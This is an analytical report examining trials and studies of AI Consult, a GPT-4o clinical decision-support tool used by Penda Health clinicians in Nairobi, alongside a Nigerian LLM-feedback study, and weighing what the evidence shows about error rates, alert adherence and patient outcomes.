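The better ratings are therefore consistent with the lack of a significant change in treatment failure, even if every better rating reflects better care. For the same reason, the ratings add little support to the idea that the tool reduces treatment failures by as much as a quarter.

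Agweyu and colleagues argue that such gains may still accumulate, and that two weeks may be too short to see the benefit of fewer errors or better continuity between visits. For example, the next clinician can see from a complete note which drug has already failed. They also cite the rollout study, in which reviewers found fewer errors with a nearly identical tool, and a small Japanese trial.

Neither study links better notes to better health. Korom and colleagues also relied on physicians who read the records afterwards. The Japanese trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, took place at Kyoto University Hospital and measured physicians' work rather than patients' health. Its model drafted notes for physicians to check, and a program that does this can improve the notes without changing how patients are treated.

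The evidence of improvement is strong for documentation but only suggestive for care, although Agweyu and colleagues write that there is "strong evidence" for both. Michigan Public reported that the panel graded the notes and judged that clinicians with the tool "produced better diagnoses and treatment plans". Listeners could take this to mean that patients received better care, which notes alone cannot establish.

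### Two clinics in Kano

In the Nigerian study, the physicians who judged the plans had also examined the patients. Abaluck and colleagues ran the study at two private clinics in the northern city of Kano between 30 January and 26 May 2025. It included 21 community health extension workers, who complete a three-year diploma focused on outreach, prevention and basic care.

The model that commented on the health workers' draft plans was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, according to the study's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025). After the health worker finished revising, a physician examined the same patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment. The health workers' plans were used only for the study, so bad advice could not hurt anyone.

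Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose age, sex and symptoms made a test reasonable. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician looked at the test results and rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. According to the analysis plan, also titled *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025), the physician had to judge each treatment against their own diagnosis. Even a minor omission, such as not advising rest, counted as an error.

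The study covered 660 visits. Because of a software fault, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first until 25 February, so Abaluck and colleagues discarded the physicians' ratings from before that date. This left 491 visits, of which 450 appear in the main comparisons of ratings.

In response to the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the advice lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of about 2.

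The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests that physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients, and missed or incorrect diagnoses did not decrease.

### The reviewers who had not met the patients

Three academic physicians, who had four years of postgraduate training, reviewed the plans of 59 patients from the records. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. Two academic reviewers rated each case. This table compares their ratings with those of the on-site physicians for the same 59 patients:

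| Problem in the plan | Academic reviewers, without AI | Change with AI | On-site physicians, without AI | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −15.8 points | 93% | −3.6 points |
| Short-term harm | 50% | −12.5 points | 91% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8.4 points | 47% | −6.5 points |

Each of the three improvements is statistically significant in the academic reviewers' ratings but not in the on-site physicians' ratings. The academic reviewers also considered the assisted plan less harmful for about 38% of patients and the unassisted plan less harmful for 13%, while the on-site physicians slightly favored the unassisted plan on this measure.

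This is a reason for some caution about judging care from records, but it is based on only 59 unusual cases. The two sets of reviewers also found similar reductions in the risk of long-term harm, although they often disagreed about which plans carried that risk. The academic reviewers also had more information than a note provides, because they saw the on-site physician's record and the test results.

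Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often mentioned the condition, although it was instructed to treat it as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. The academic reviewers gave more credit for the extra care than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have been right, since high blood pressure causes harm over years. Or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient who came about a painful leg was unlikely to keep taking blood pressure tablets.

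### What the laboratory found

Test results do not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. The next table shows how many patients with an abnormal result would have been tested under each plan, and how many tests would have come back normal. Abaluck and colleagues counted patients without relevant symptoms as normal.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an abnormal result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
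| Found by the health worker alone | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Found after AI advice | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Found by the physician's own tests | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Normal tests, health worker alone | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Normal tests, after AI advice | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Normal tests, physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The advice spared 22 patients an unnecessary malaria test. It also led to 36 more tests for urinary infection or anaemia that came back normal, and to the detection of two more cases. The extra tests might still be worthwhile at about 50 US cents each, but anaemia remained undetected in 44 of the 49 patients who had it. Treatment that did not match the test results was about as common after the advice as before.

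The model's advice made the note worse in only one malaria case, because the health worker misunderstood it. The advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The physicians' own plans would have missed 45 of the 49 anaemia cases, so their judgment is not a perfect standard either. But the laboratory results give no reason to think the physicians overlooked a large improvement.

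### Why so many changes helped so little

Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to classify the advice. The original model had recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed 37% of the changes towards the physician's plan and 34% of those away from it, so they barely filtered the advice.

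To test whether incomplete notes had misled the model, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and asked the model for advice again. Its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still recommended more than one change per patient that led away from the physician's plan, so better note-taking alone would not have fixed the problem.

### How far this applies in Kenya

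The Nigerian health workers were working beyond their usual role, and outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. Kenyan clinical officers train to diagnose and prescribe on their own, so they may be better at rejecting bad advice and may make fewer mistakes that a model can correct.

The tools also differ. The Nigerian model commented once on a finished draft, usually with several suggestions. AI Consult runs GPT-4o throughout the visit, and its prompts and thresholds had been adjusted for months at Penda. A Kenyan clinician can act on an alert while the patient is still in the room, such as by measuring a breathing rate, whereas the Nigerian study tested only changes to a written plan. The Kenyan results could also reflect what clinicians learned from weeks of alerts, which the Nigerian comparison could not capture because the same health worker wrote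 both plans for each patient.

For these reasons, the small effect in Kano is a poor forecast of the effect in Nairobi. The measurement problem in Kano is much more relevant, because the Kenyan panel also worked from notes, as the academic reviewers in Kano largely did, and had no independent examination to compare them with. The Kenyan ratings could therefore overstate how much treatment improved, even if the panel rated every note fairly.

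Penda could check the accuracy of the clinical officers' notes by having a physician re-examine some patients from both groups right after their visits and compare the findings with the notes. Its Nairobi clinics already have laboratories that could run tests as part of the re-examination.

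## The red alerts and what clinicians did with them

Most of AI Consult's red alerts gave good advice, but clinicians seldom followed all of it. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 (91.8%) definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and 40 (4.0%) neutral. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully (19.5%), 573 partly (57.3%) and 232 not at all (23.2%).

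If the 1,000 reviewed alerts are typical of the trial's red alerts, about 3% to 6% of all red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 1,000. The review also left out yellow alerts and green ticks, so the trial has no figure for how often the tool missed a serious problem.

The panel then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice, or not to, was justified. It found 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. This sounds as if clinicians dismissed good advice most of the time, but the flow diagram that Agweyu and colleagues published gives a different picture:

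| Panel's rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Decisions the panel found justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

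### Half-followed advice

Clinicians had followed part of the advice in 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions (68%), none of it in 214, and all of it in 15.

The panel apparently expected clinicians to follow good advice completely. Of the cases where clinicians followed an alert in full, it approved 180 and did not approve 15. These counts match the number of fully followed alerts that were definitely or mostly safe and the number that were neutral or unsafe, respectively.

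Following only part of an alert can be sensible, for instance when one of its four suggestions is unsound. Clinicians partly followed 298 alerts that the panel rated mostly safe. But the panel accepted only 86 cases of partial adherence in total, so it must have found at least 212 of those 298 unjustified. By the same reasoning, clinicians left at least 634 good alerts partly or wholly unused without a reason the panel accepted.

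How much partial adherence mattered to patients depends on which parts of the alert clinicians left out. Suppose a red alert for a coughing child recommends counting the child's breaths, stopping an antibiotic and telling the mother which warning signs to look for. A clinician who counts the breaths and stops the antibiotic but forgets the warning signs has partly followed the alert. So has one who only adds a line about warning signs to the note, but the child benefits much less. Agweyu and colleagues do not report which parts clinicians left out or why. Some patients may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, and some clinicians may have done what the alert recommended without recording it.

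### Good and bad alerts

Clinicians were somewhat selective, at least partly following 78% of the good alerts and 60% of the unsafe or inappropriate ones. But they followed about a fifth of each kind in full (180 of 918 good alerts and 9 of 42 unsafe or inappropriate ones), and ignored a larger share of the alerts rated definitely safe (26%) than of those rated mostly safe (18%). Health workers in the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

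If clinicians had followed every red alert in the sample in full, they would have followed 918 good alerts instead of 180, and 42 bad ones instead of 9. That is about 22 more good alerts for each additional bad one. Most clinics would probably accept that, unless the bad advice was much more harmful than the good advice was helpful. The panel's ratings do not measure how much harm or benefit each alert could have caused.

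### Harmful advice from the first version

More worryingly, the earlier safety study of AI Consult's first version, published in Nature Health, seems to show that clinicians adopted harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. That version also used GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 randomly chosen visits from July to September 2024, with each age group represented in proportion.

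The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). They rated the safety concern as major in 37 visits and minor in 78. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) and the omission of a critical possible diagnosis (37 cases). Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42, so at least part of it reached the final record in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

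In 547 visits, the doctors also saw a safety risk in the clinician's first note. The clinician removed or reduced the risk after the tool's advice in 118 of these visits, or 22%. In another 362, the tool gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with the risky plan.

Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% with the 22% and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because harmful advice could count as followed even when the clinician did nothing. The researchers' audit of the cases with major concerns found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note. If the clinician left the note alone, the "harmful advice" stayed in the final record. Helpful advice counted only if the clinician changed something. Since clinicians left 62% of all notes unchanged,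 this difference alone could produce a large gap.

The audit also found that many of the major concerns were matters of judgment, and that one reviewer had raised 10 of the 37. In the trial, clinicians using version 2 were more likely to follow good alerts than bad ones. The safety study is therefore poor evidence that clinicians prefer bad advice, and better evidence that they often leave a plan unchanged, whether the tool endorsed it or warned against it.

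*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are not yet safe enough to make clinical decisions on their own, and cites the harmful recommendations as an example of good average performance hiding occasional danger. This is fair for the 115 cases. However, the article calls the study prospective, although the researchers worked from old records, and it repeats the adoption figure without mentioning that clinicians made some of the errors themselves.

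The 7.8% and 4.2% figures also do not establish that version 2 was safer, because different doctors produced them using different scales. The safety study covered only the "comprehensive" reply, which ran to several paragraphs, while the trial's panel rated short alerts about problems that the tool classified as critical.

The doctors found invented or inaccurate content in 50 of the first version's replies (3.4%). Some of these mistakes came from unfamiliarity with Kenyan clinics. In one reply, the model read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In others, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although slightly lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

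### What clinicians said about the advice

Obong'o and colleagues interviewed 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, about the same first version. Use of the tool had grown from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Twenty of the 42 said the tool gave them additional insights or useful feedback, and 13 said it prompted steps they might have overlooked.

The clinicians complained mostly that the tool was poorly adapted to Kenya. One said it "sometimes recommends medications that aren't available in Kenya", and others found that its advice on dehydration or diabetes differed from the national protocol. Four people had seen it misidentify medicines, for example by mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. In the safety study, Agweyu and colleagues suggest that such mistakes reduced clinicians' trust in the tool and led them to ignore good advice too.

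Distrust is a plausible explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole one. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The clinicians who rated replies may have been the tool's keenest users. Even so, many clinicians seem to have approved of the advice in general but changed nothing during the visit itself.

Confidence and workload probably contributed. Some clinicians consulted the tool only about complex or unclear cases, and others used it occasionally to confirm a decision they had already made. Version 2 no longer depends on clinicians asking for advice, but a confident clinician can still dismiss an alert.

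Clinicians also preferred short replies, choosing the one-paragraph summary in 61% of their requests and the comprehensive reply in 15%. Nine people thought the tool could lengthen a visit, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. Slow or broken internet connections were also frustrating.

### What one infant's case can establish

The most persuasive example of the tool being useful is the case of a four-month-old boy whose heart defect Vyonne Njeri found. He was not in the trial, which ended in July 2025. Michigan Public reported in July 2026 that his visit had taken place "a few months ago". The alert was also yellow, so the panel's review of red alerts and its adherence figures do not cover alerts like this one.

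The case shows that the tool can change a diagnosis in a busy clinic, even through an alert that clinicians can ignore. Njeri's claim that the boy would otherwise have gone home is believable, but another clinician might have heard the murmur at a later visit. The benefit would then have been an earlier diagnosis.

This case cannot show how often this happens. A fever raises the heart rate, so many babies with ordinary infections could trigger the same alert. To judge the alert's value, Penda would need to count how often it appears, how often clinicians then listen to the heart, how many children they refer, and how many of those have a defect. Even if the alert found a heart defect in one of every 1,000 visits, which would be remarkable, that would have meant only about five in the trial's AI group.

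Njeri told NPR that the recommendations are helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. This is compatible with the panel's ratings, because advice can be safe and appropriate without telling the clinician anything new. It may also explain some of the partial adherence, since a clinician who finds half of the advice useful has little reason to work through every suggestion.

### An outdated model or unused advice?

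Agweyu and colleagues offer two possible reasons why better advice did not clearly benefit patients. One is the model, as they expect newer ones to reason better and give safer advice. They call their result a "temporal benchmark", meaning that it applies to the tool as it was in 2025. The other reason is that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect.

The ratings of the red alerts favour the second explanation. If a perfect model had made all 1,000 alerts good, and clinicians had still fully followed about 20% of good alerts, they would have fully followed about 196 instead of 180. If the model had stayed the same and clinicians had fully followed half of the good alerts, they would have fully followed 459.

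Full adherence would not necessarily have produced a visible benefit, however. If partly following an alert brings half of its value, clinicians obtained about 49% of what the good red alerts offered:

(180 + 532 ÷ 2) ÷ 918 ≈ 0.49

On that assumption, the tool's effect would have roughly doubled if clinicians had followed all the good advice. If the tool prevented 23% of treatment failures, as the adjusted estimate suggests, doubling that would come close to the 50% reduction the trial was designed to detect. If it prevented only 5%, the doubled effect would be about 10%, which a trial of this size would almost certainly have missed. The smaller figure is quite possible, because many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did.

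A newer model could still help in ways that these calculations leave out. It might catch problems that GPT-4o passed with a green tick, which nobody counted in the trial. It might also raise fewer unnecessary alerts, have more information about the medicines in a Kenyan pharmacy and change its assessment less often during a visit. These improvements could make clinicians more willing to heed its alerts.

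### Newer models and Kenyan doctors

The best local evidence on newer models comes from written cases, or vignettes. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of five models with those of Kenyan doctors. Nurses from three counties wrote the cases to reflect problems they met at work. Six experienced family physicians, who may also have been the trial's expert panel, rated the answers to 507 of the cases without being told who or what had written each answer.

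The models were GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash and MedGemma from Google, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

| What the physicians rated | Doctors | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Absence of critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
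| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Absence of irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

These gaps are large, but the comparison was uneven. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their typical answer was 100 words. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer has more room for a warning or a second diagnosis, and its length and style could reveal to the physicians that a model wrote it. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against treating the scores as a measure of performance with real patients.

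The comparison also provides little evidence about whether a newer model would have changed the trial's result. GPT-4o was not among the five models, so the comparison did not measure how much better the others were than GPT-4o. All 51 clinicians were medical graduates, more than half of them with less than a year of experience, and none were clinical officers. The models answered alone, whereas AI Consult depends on clinicians changing what they have already written.

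The five models scored similarly, although o3 usually scored slightly higher. If GPT-4o would have scored about as well, switching to any of them would have improved the advice only slightly. Penda had also avoided reasoning models such as o3 because it expected their advice to arrive too late.

All five models are now old as well, since Mwaniki and colleagues collected the answers in July and August 2025. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026) covers much later models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Newer models may be fast enough for Penda's clinics and still reason well, which would remove the compromise that led Penda to choose GPT-4o.

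Researchers could test part of the model explanation without a new trial. Once the trial's data are public, they could give the clinicians' entries to a current model and have a panel rate its advice and GPT-4o's without knowing which model gave which. That would show whether the newer model finds important problems that GPT-4o missed. To learn whether clinicians would act on the newer model's advice, Penda could randomly assign some clinicians to each model and measure adherence, which it raised through coaching during the rollout study.

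"Temporal benchmark" is therefore a reasonable description of the advice. But it is a weaker reason to expect better patient outcomes from a newer model, which would not by itself give clinicians more time or make mild illnesses respond to treatment. On the present evidence, replacing GPT-4o without changing how clinicians use the advice would probably have made only a modest difference.

### Could the tool weaken clinicians' skills?

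Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated reasoning for a long time could lose some of their skills, and they call for research into designs that encourage clinicians to think for themselves. Mwaniki and colleagues raise the same concern, but add that health workers could also learn from a model that shows them how an expert reasons. Eight of the people Obong’o and colleagues interviewed said they had learned from the tool.

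Clinicians completely followed only a fifth of the red alerts, which gives little sign that they obeyed the tool blindly. They could still come to depend on it in a less obvious way. A clinician who expects a warning whenever something is wrong may stop checking for problems and rely on a green tick instead of an examination. The trial was not designed to detect this. It enrolled patients for only 12 weeks, and clinicians in the AI group kept the tool throughout.

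Penda could test whether AI Consult weakens clinicians' skills by switching it off for a few weeks for those who have used it for a year or more. Physicians could re-examine some of these clinicians' patients and check whether the clinicians missed more problems than similar clinicians who had never used the tool. If so, Penda would know that the tool had weakened their skills, and that a network failure would leave patients worse off than if the clinic had never adopted it.

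## The 2025 rollout study in the same clinics

Just before the trial, Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians in 15 of the same clinics. Physicians who later read the records found fewer errors among clinicians who had the tool, but patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. The rollout also makes the trial's result harder to interpret, because some of the trial's control clinicians may have learned from AI Consult a few weeks earlier.

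### How Penda and OpenAI ran the study

The rollout lasted from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without AI Consult, so every clinic had both groups. For the later trial, the statistician balanced only the overall number of clinicians in each group. Some clinicians left Penda before the rollout began, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without it.

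For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode". GPT-4o checked their visits, and the system stored the alerts without showing them to the clinicians. Korom and colleagues could therefore count the alerts these clinicians would have received.

Penda treated February as an induction period, when clinicians got used to the tool and engineers fixed problems. The main results use data from 1 March onwards.

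OpenAI helped to judge a product built on its own model. It paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and employed seven of the 18 authors. It also advised on the tool's further development, according to its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). The best safeguard against bias was that the physicians did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that the study concerned an AI tool. The researchers published their analysis code but not the patient data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

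The widely quoted total of 39,849 visits is probably an error. Korom and colleagues list 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without it, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI gives the first number as 20,859, which would make the total 39,849, so somebody apparently swapped two digits. Korom and colleagues repeat the mismatched figures in a 2026 abstract. The difference of 270 visits is too small to matter for the results.

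### Errors in the records

The researchers randomly selected 5,666 visits for review by a panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. For each visit, a physician scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

The error rates in this table follow from the published reductions and the number of errors that Korom and colleagues expect the tool to prevent each year.

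| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These intervals treat visits as independent. A model that accounted for clustering by clinician and for differences between clinics and patients gave similar reductions of 16.8% in diagnostic errors and 12.2% in treatment errors, both statistically significant. The reduction in testing errors was no longer significant.

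The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and the researchers measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors, which researchers conventionally call "fair" agreement. Because about half of visits had treatment errors, two physicians would agree by chance about 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time.

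If raters make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, those mistakes can make a real difference look smaller but cannot create one. The low agreement between raters is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the reductions. It does make the error rates themselves less trustworthy, because a second physician would have reversed many of the individual judgments.

As in the trial, the physicians may have judged care with AI Consult to be better partly because the notes were fuller. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. This difference could explain much of the large fall in history-taking errors. It explains the fall in treatment errors less well, though it could still account for some of it, because the physicians counted missing advice and follow-up plans as treatment errors.

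Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the visits. The models' ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 21.5% and 19.1%. The physicians' smaller figures are better to use, because clinicians in the AI group had been revising their notes in response to feedback from another OpenAI model. The models' ratings may therefore partly reflect how well the notes suited a language model, a possibility that Korom and colleagues acknowledge.

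### Errors behind a green tick

Unlike the trial, the rollout also provides an estimate of how often AI Consult passed a mistake. When the tool's final check of the diagnosis was green, physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 35.3% after a yellow result and 46.2% after a red one. For treatment, the error rate was 33.6% after a green result and 68.1% after a red one.

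The colours were therefore informative about diagnosis and treatment, but physicians still found errors in many visits marked with a green tick. The colours were uninformative about tests, where physicians found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. Many of the errors in green-tick visits were probably minor or debatable, given how often the physicians disagreed. Even so, a clinician who relied on the tick instead of checking would miss many mistakes.

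### What patients reported

Penda routinely phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. The researchers counted anyone who felt about the same or worse as "not feeling better". They also compared what other care patients had sought and the answers of about 500 patients whom Penda had called after one day because they seemed more seriously ill.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult | P value |
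|---|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better after eight days | 3.8% | 4.3% | 0.234 |
| Saw a pharmacist | 3.4% | 3.5% | 0.687 |
| Went to another clinic or hospital without a referral | 3.0% | 2.9% | 0.803 |
| Made an unplanned visit to Penda | 6.0% | 6.2% | 0.532 |
| Feeling worse after one day | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.737 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The share of patients still unwell after eight days was 12% lower in the AI group, in relative terms. If about 39% of the main period's patients answered, as in the study as a whole, the 95% interval runs from 28% lower to 8% higher. This range includes both a useful benefit and no benefit, much like the trial's adjusted result for treatment failure.

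Even this estimate is fragile because only 38.5% of patients in the AI group and 38.6% in the other group answered the call. The similar rates are reassuring, but they don't show that the people who answered resembled those who didn't. The difference between the groups would disappear if patients who didn't answer were just 0.3 percentage points more likely to be unwell in the AI group than in the other group. The 2026 trial lost fewer than 1% of patients to follow-up, which makes its outcome data much more trustworthy.

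The figures for unplanned visits to Penda may be the most informative in the table. Their published intervals are so narrow that the figures must cover nearly all visits in the main period, presumably because Penda could count returns in its own records. If they do, the ratio between the groups is 0.97, with an interval of about 0.87 to 1.07 before allowing for clustering, so a fall of a quarter in all unplanned visits is very unlikely.

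This is some evidence against a large effect on treatment failure, which also included return visits. It is not decisive, because the trial's panel counted a return visit only if the original problem was unresolved. If most of the rollout's unplanned visits were for new problems, a real fall in visits for unresolved ones would be hard to detect.

Comparing the two tables also helps explain why fewer errors made so little difference to patients. Physicians found a treatment error in at least half of visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within eight days. Most of these errors cannot have prevented a quick recovery, although some may have caused harm later or exposed patients to unnecessary drugs.

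### When better treatment sends patients elsewhere

Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% (95% interval 6.7% to 9.4%) sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% (10.4% to 14.4%) of those who had received only appropriate medicines. The second group may have gone elsewhere more often because some were disappointed not to get a medicine they wanted.

Another possible explanation is that clinicians give unnecessary drugs mostly for mild illnesses, which clear up before patients consider a second visit. Both percentages are also above 6.4%, although according to the study's table of outcomes, at most 6.4% of patients in either group saw a pharmacist or went to another clinic. The analysis must have used a different definition or a different set of patients, and Korom and colleagues do not say which.

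If disappointment does lead patients to seek care elsewhere, any outcome that counts return visits can make good care look worse. Suppose AI Consult spared 70 of every 1,000 patients an inappropriate medicine, and each of them became 4.4 percentage points more likely to seek care elsewhere. That would add about three visits per 1,000 patients. If all of them counted as treatment failures, they would hide a substantial part of a real improvement, because the trial's best estimate of the benefit was five fewer failures per 1,000.

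The actual distortion in the trial was probably much smaller. Clinicians with AI Consult still gave antibiotics to most patients with a fever, so the tool can't have left many patients disappointed. The panel would also have rejected visits by patients whose symptoms had cleared. The distortion would be larger with a tool that prevented more unnecessary prescriptions.

### Twelve safety reports and two deaths

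Any Penda employee can file a patient safety report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. Staff filed 12 during the rollout, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other. Because a report is filed only if someone notices a problem and decides to report it, the counts cannot show which group was safer.

Penda's review of the individual cases is more useful. In three of the five reports from the group without the tool, AI Consult had raised red alerts in shadow mode that might have prevented the mistake if clinicians had seen them. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The hidden alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

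In three of the seven reports from the AI group, following the tool's advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these reports was about an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level, who also died. Several red alerts had recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The clinician may never have seen them, because the infant died early in the induction period, when red alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

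Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths, although the young adult's clinician had no access to the alerts.

Such alerts look more decisive in hindsight than they would have been at the time. Without the tool's influence, at least one first check was red in 45% to 50% of visits, so a red alert alone means little. In both deaths, however, the alerts concerned the dangerous problem itself. A clinician who saw and followed them could plausibly have helped, though nobody can know whether either patient would have survived.

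In three other AI group cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course: a child was wrongly diagnosed with a stomach ulcer, a case involved a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, and a positive test for a stomach infection was overlooked. The remaining three reports, one from the AI group, concerned visits where the record had too little information or the patient left before care was complete. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but a review of 12 reports could easily miss a rare or subtle harm.

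### Coaching in the rollout

In February, clinicians often ignored the red alerts. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red when last checked. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so having the tool made little difference.

From March, Penda pushed clinicians to use AI Consult. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and managers publicly recognized those who used the tool well. Clinicians were also shown their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against colleagues, which surprised many of them. Coaches asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some had been entering prescriptions after the patient had collected the medicine.

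The left-in-red rate in the AI group then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The most responsive tenth of clinicians in the AI group ended with almost no unresolved red alerts, but the least responsive got worse again towards the end.

The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the induction period and 12.7% afterwards. For diagnostic errors, the reduction rose from 6.4% to 16.0%. Korom and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call the later effect "significantly greater", because comparing the published confidence intervals gives a P value of about 0.07 for the change in treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors. Engineers had also made the tool faster and more reliable during February, so coaching may explain only part of the improvement.

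The trial's researchers used no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool. They do not report a left-in-red rate. They found that clinicians fully followed about a fifth of red alerts, but that is a different measure, so the two studies cannot show how much adherence fell without the campaign. Some of the coached habits may also have lasted into the trial. But if coaching caused much of the improvement in the rollout, clinicians in the trial probably used the tool less effectively, and the result may understate what AI Consult could do with steady support from managers.

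The median visit in the rollout took longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Coached clinicians may have spent longer dealing with alerts, which would fit both results. However, even clinicians without the tool took two minutes longer in the rollout than in the trial, so the studies may have measured visits differently or included different kinds of patients.

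The model may also have differed. OpenAI describes the rollout's model as GPT-4o from August 2024, but the trial article gives May 2025 as the release date of the trial's model.

### Whether control clinicians had already learned from the tool

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled the trial's first patient on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. About 96% of the patients in the trial's main analysis came from the rollout's 15 clinics. Penda had 106 clinicians in the rollout study and 103 in the trial. Unless an unusual number left in between, many of them must have taken part in both.

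If the trial's statistician ignored the old groups when drawing new ones, about half of the 51 control clinicians would have used version 2 for up to 11 weeks before losing access to it. Neither the trial article nor PATH's summary of the plan gives the actual number or mentions any step to keep former users out of the control group. Carry-over from the rollout is therefore possible but not established.

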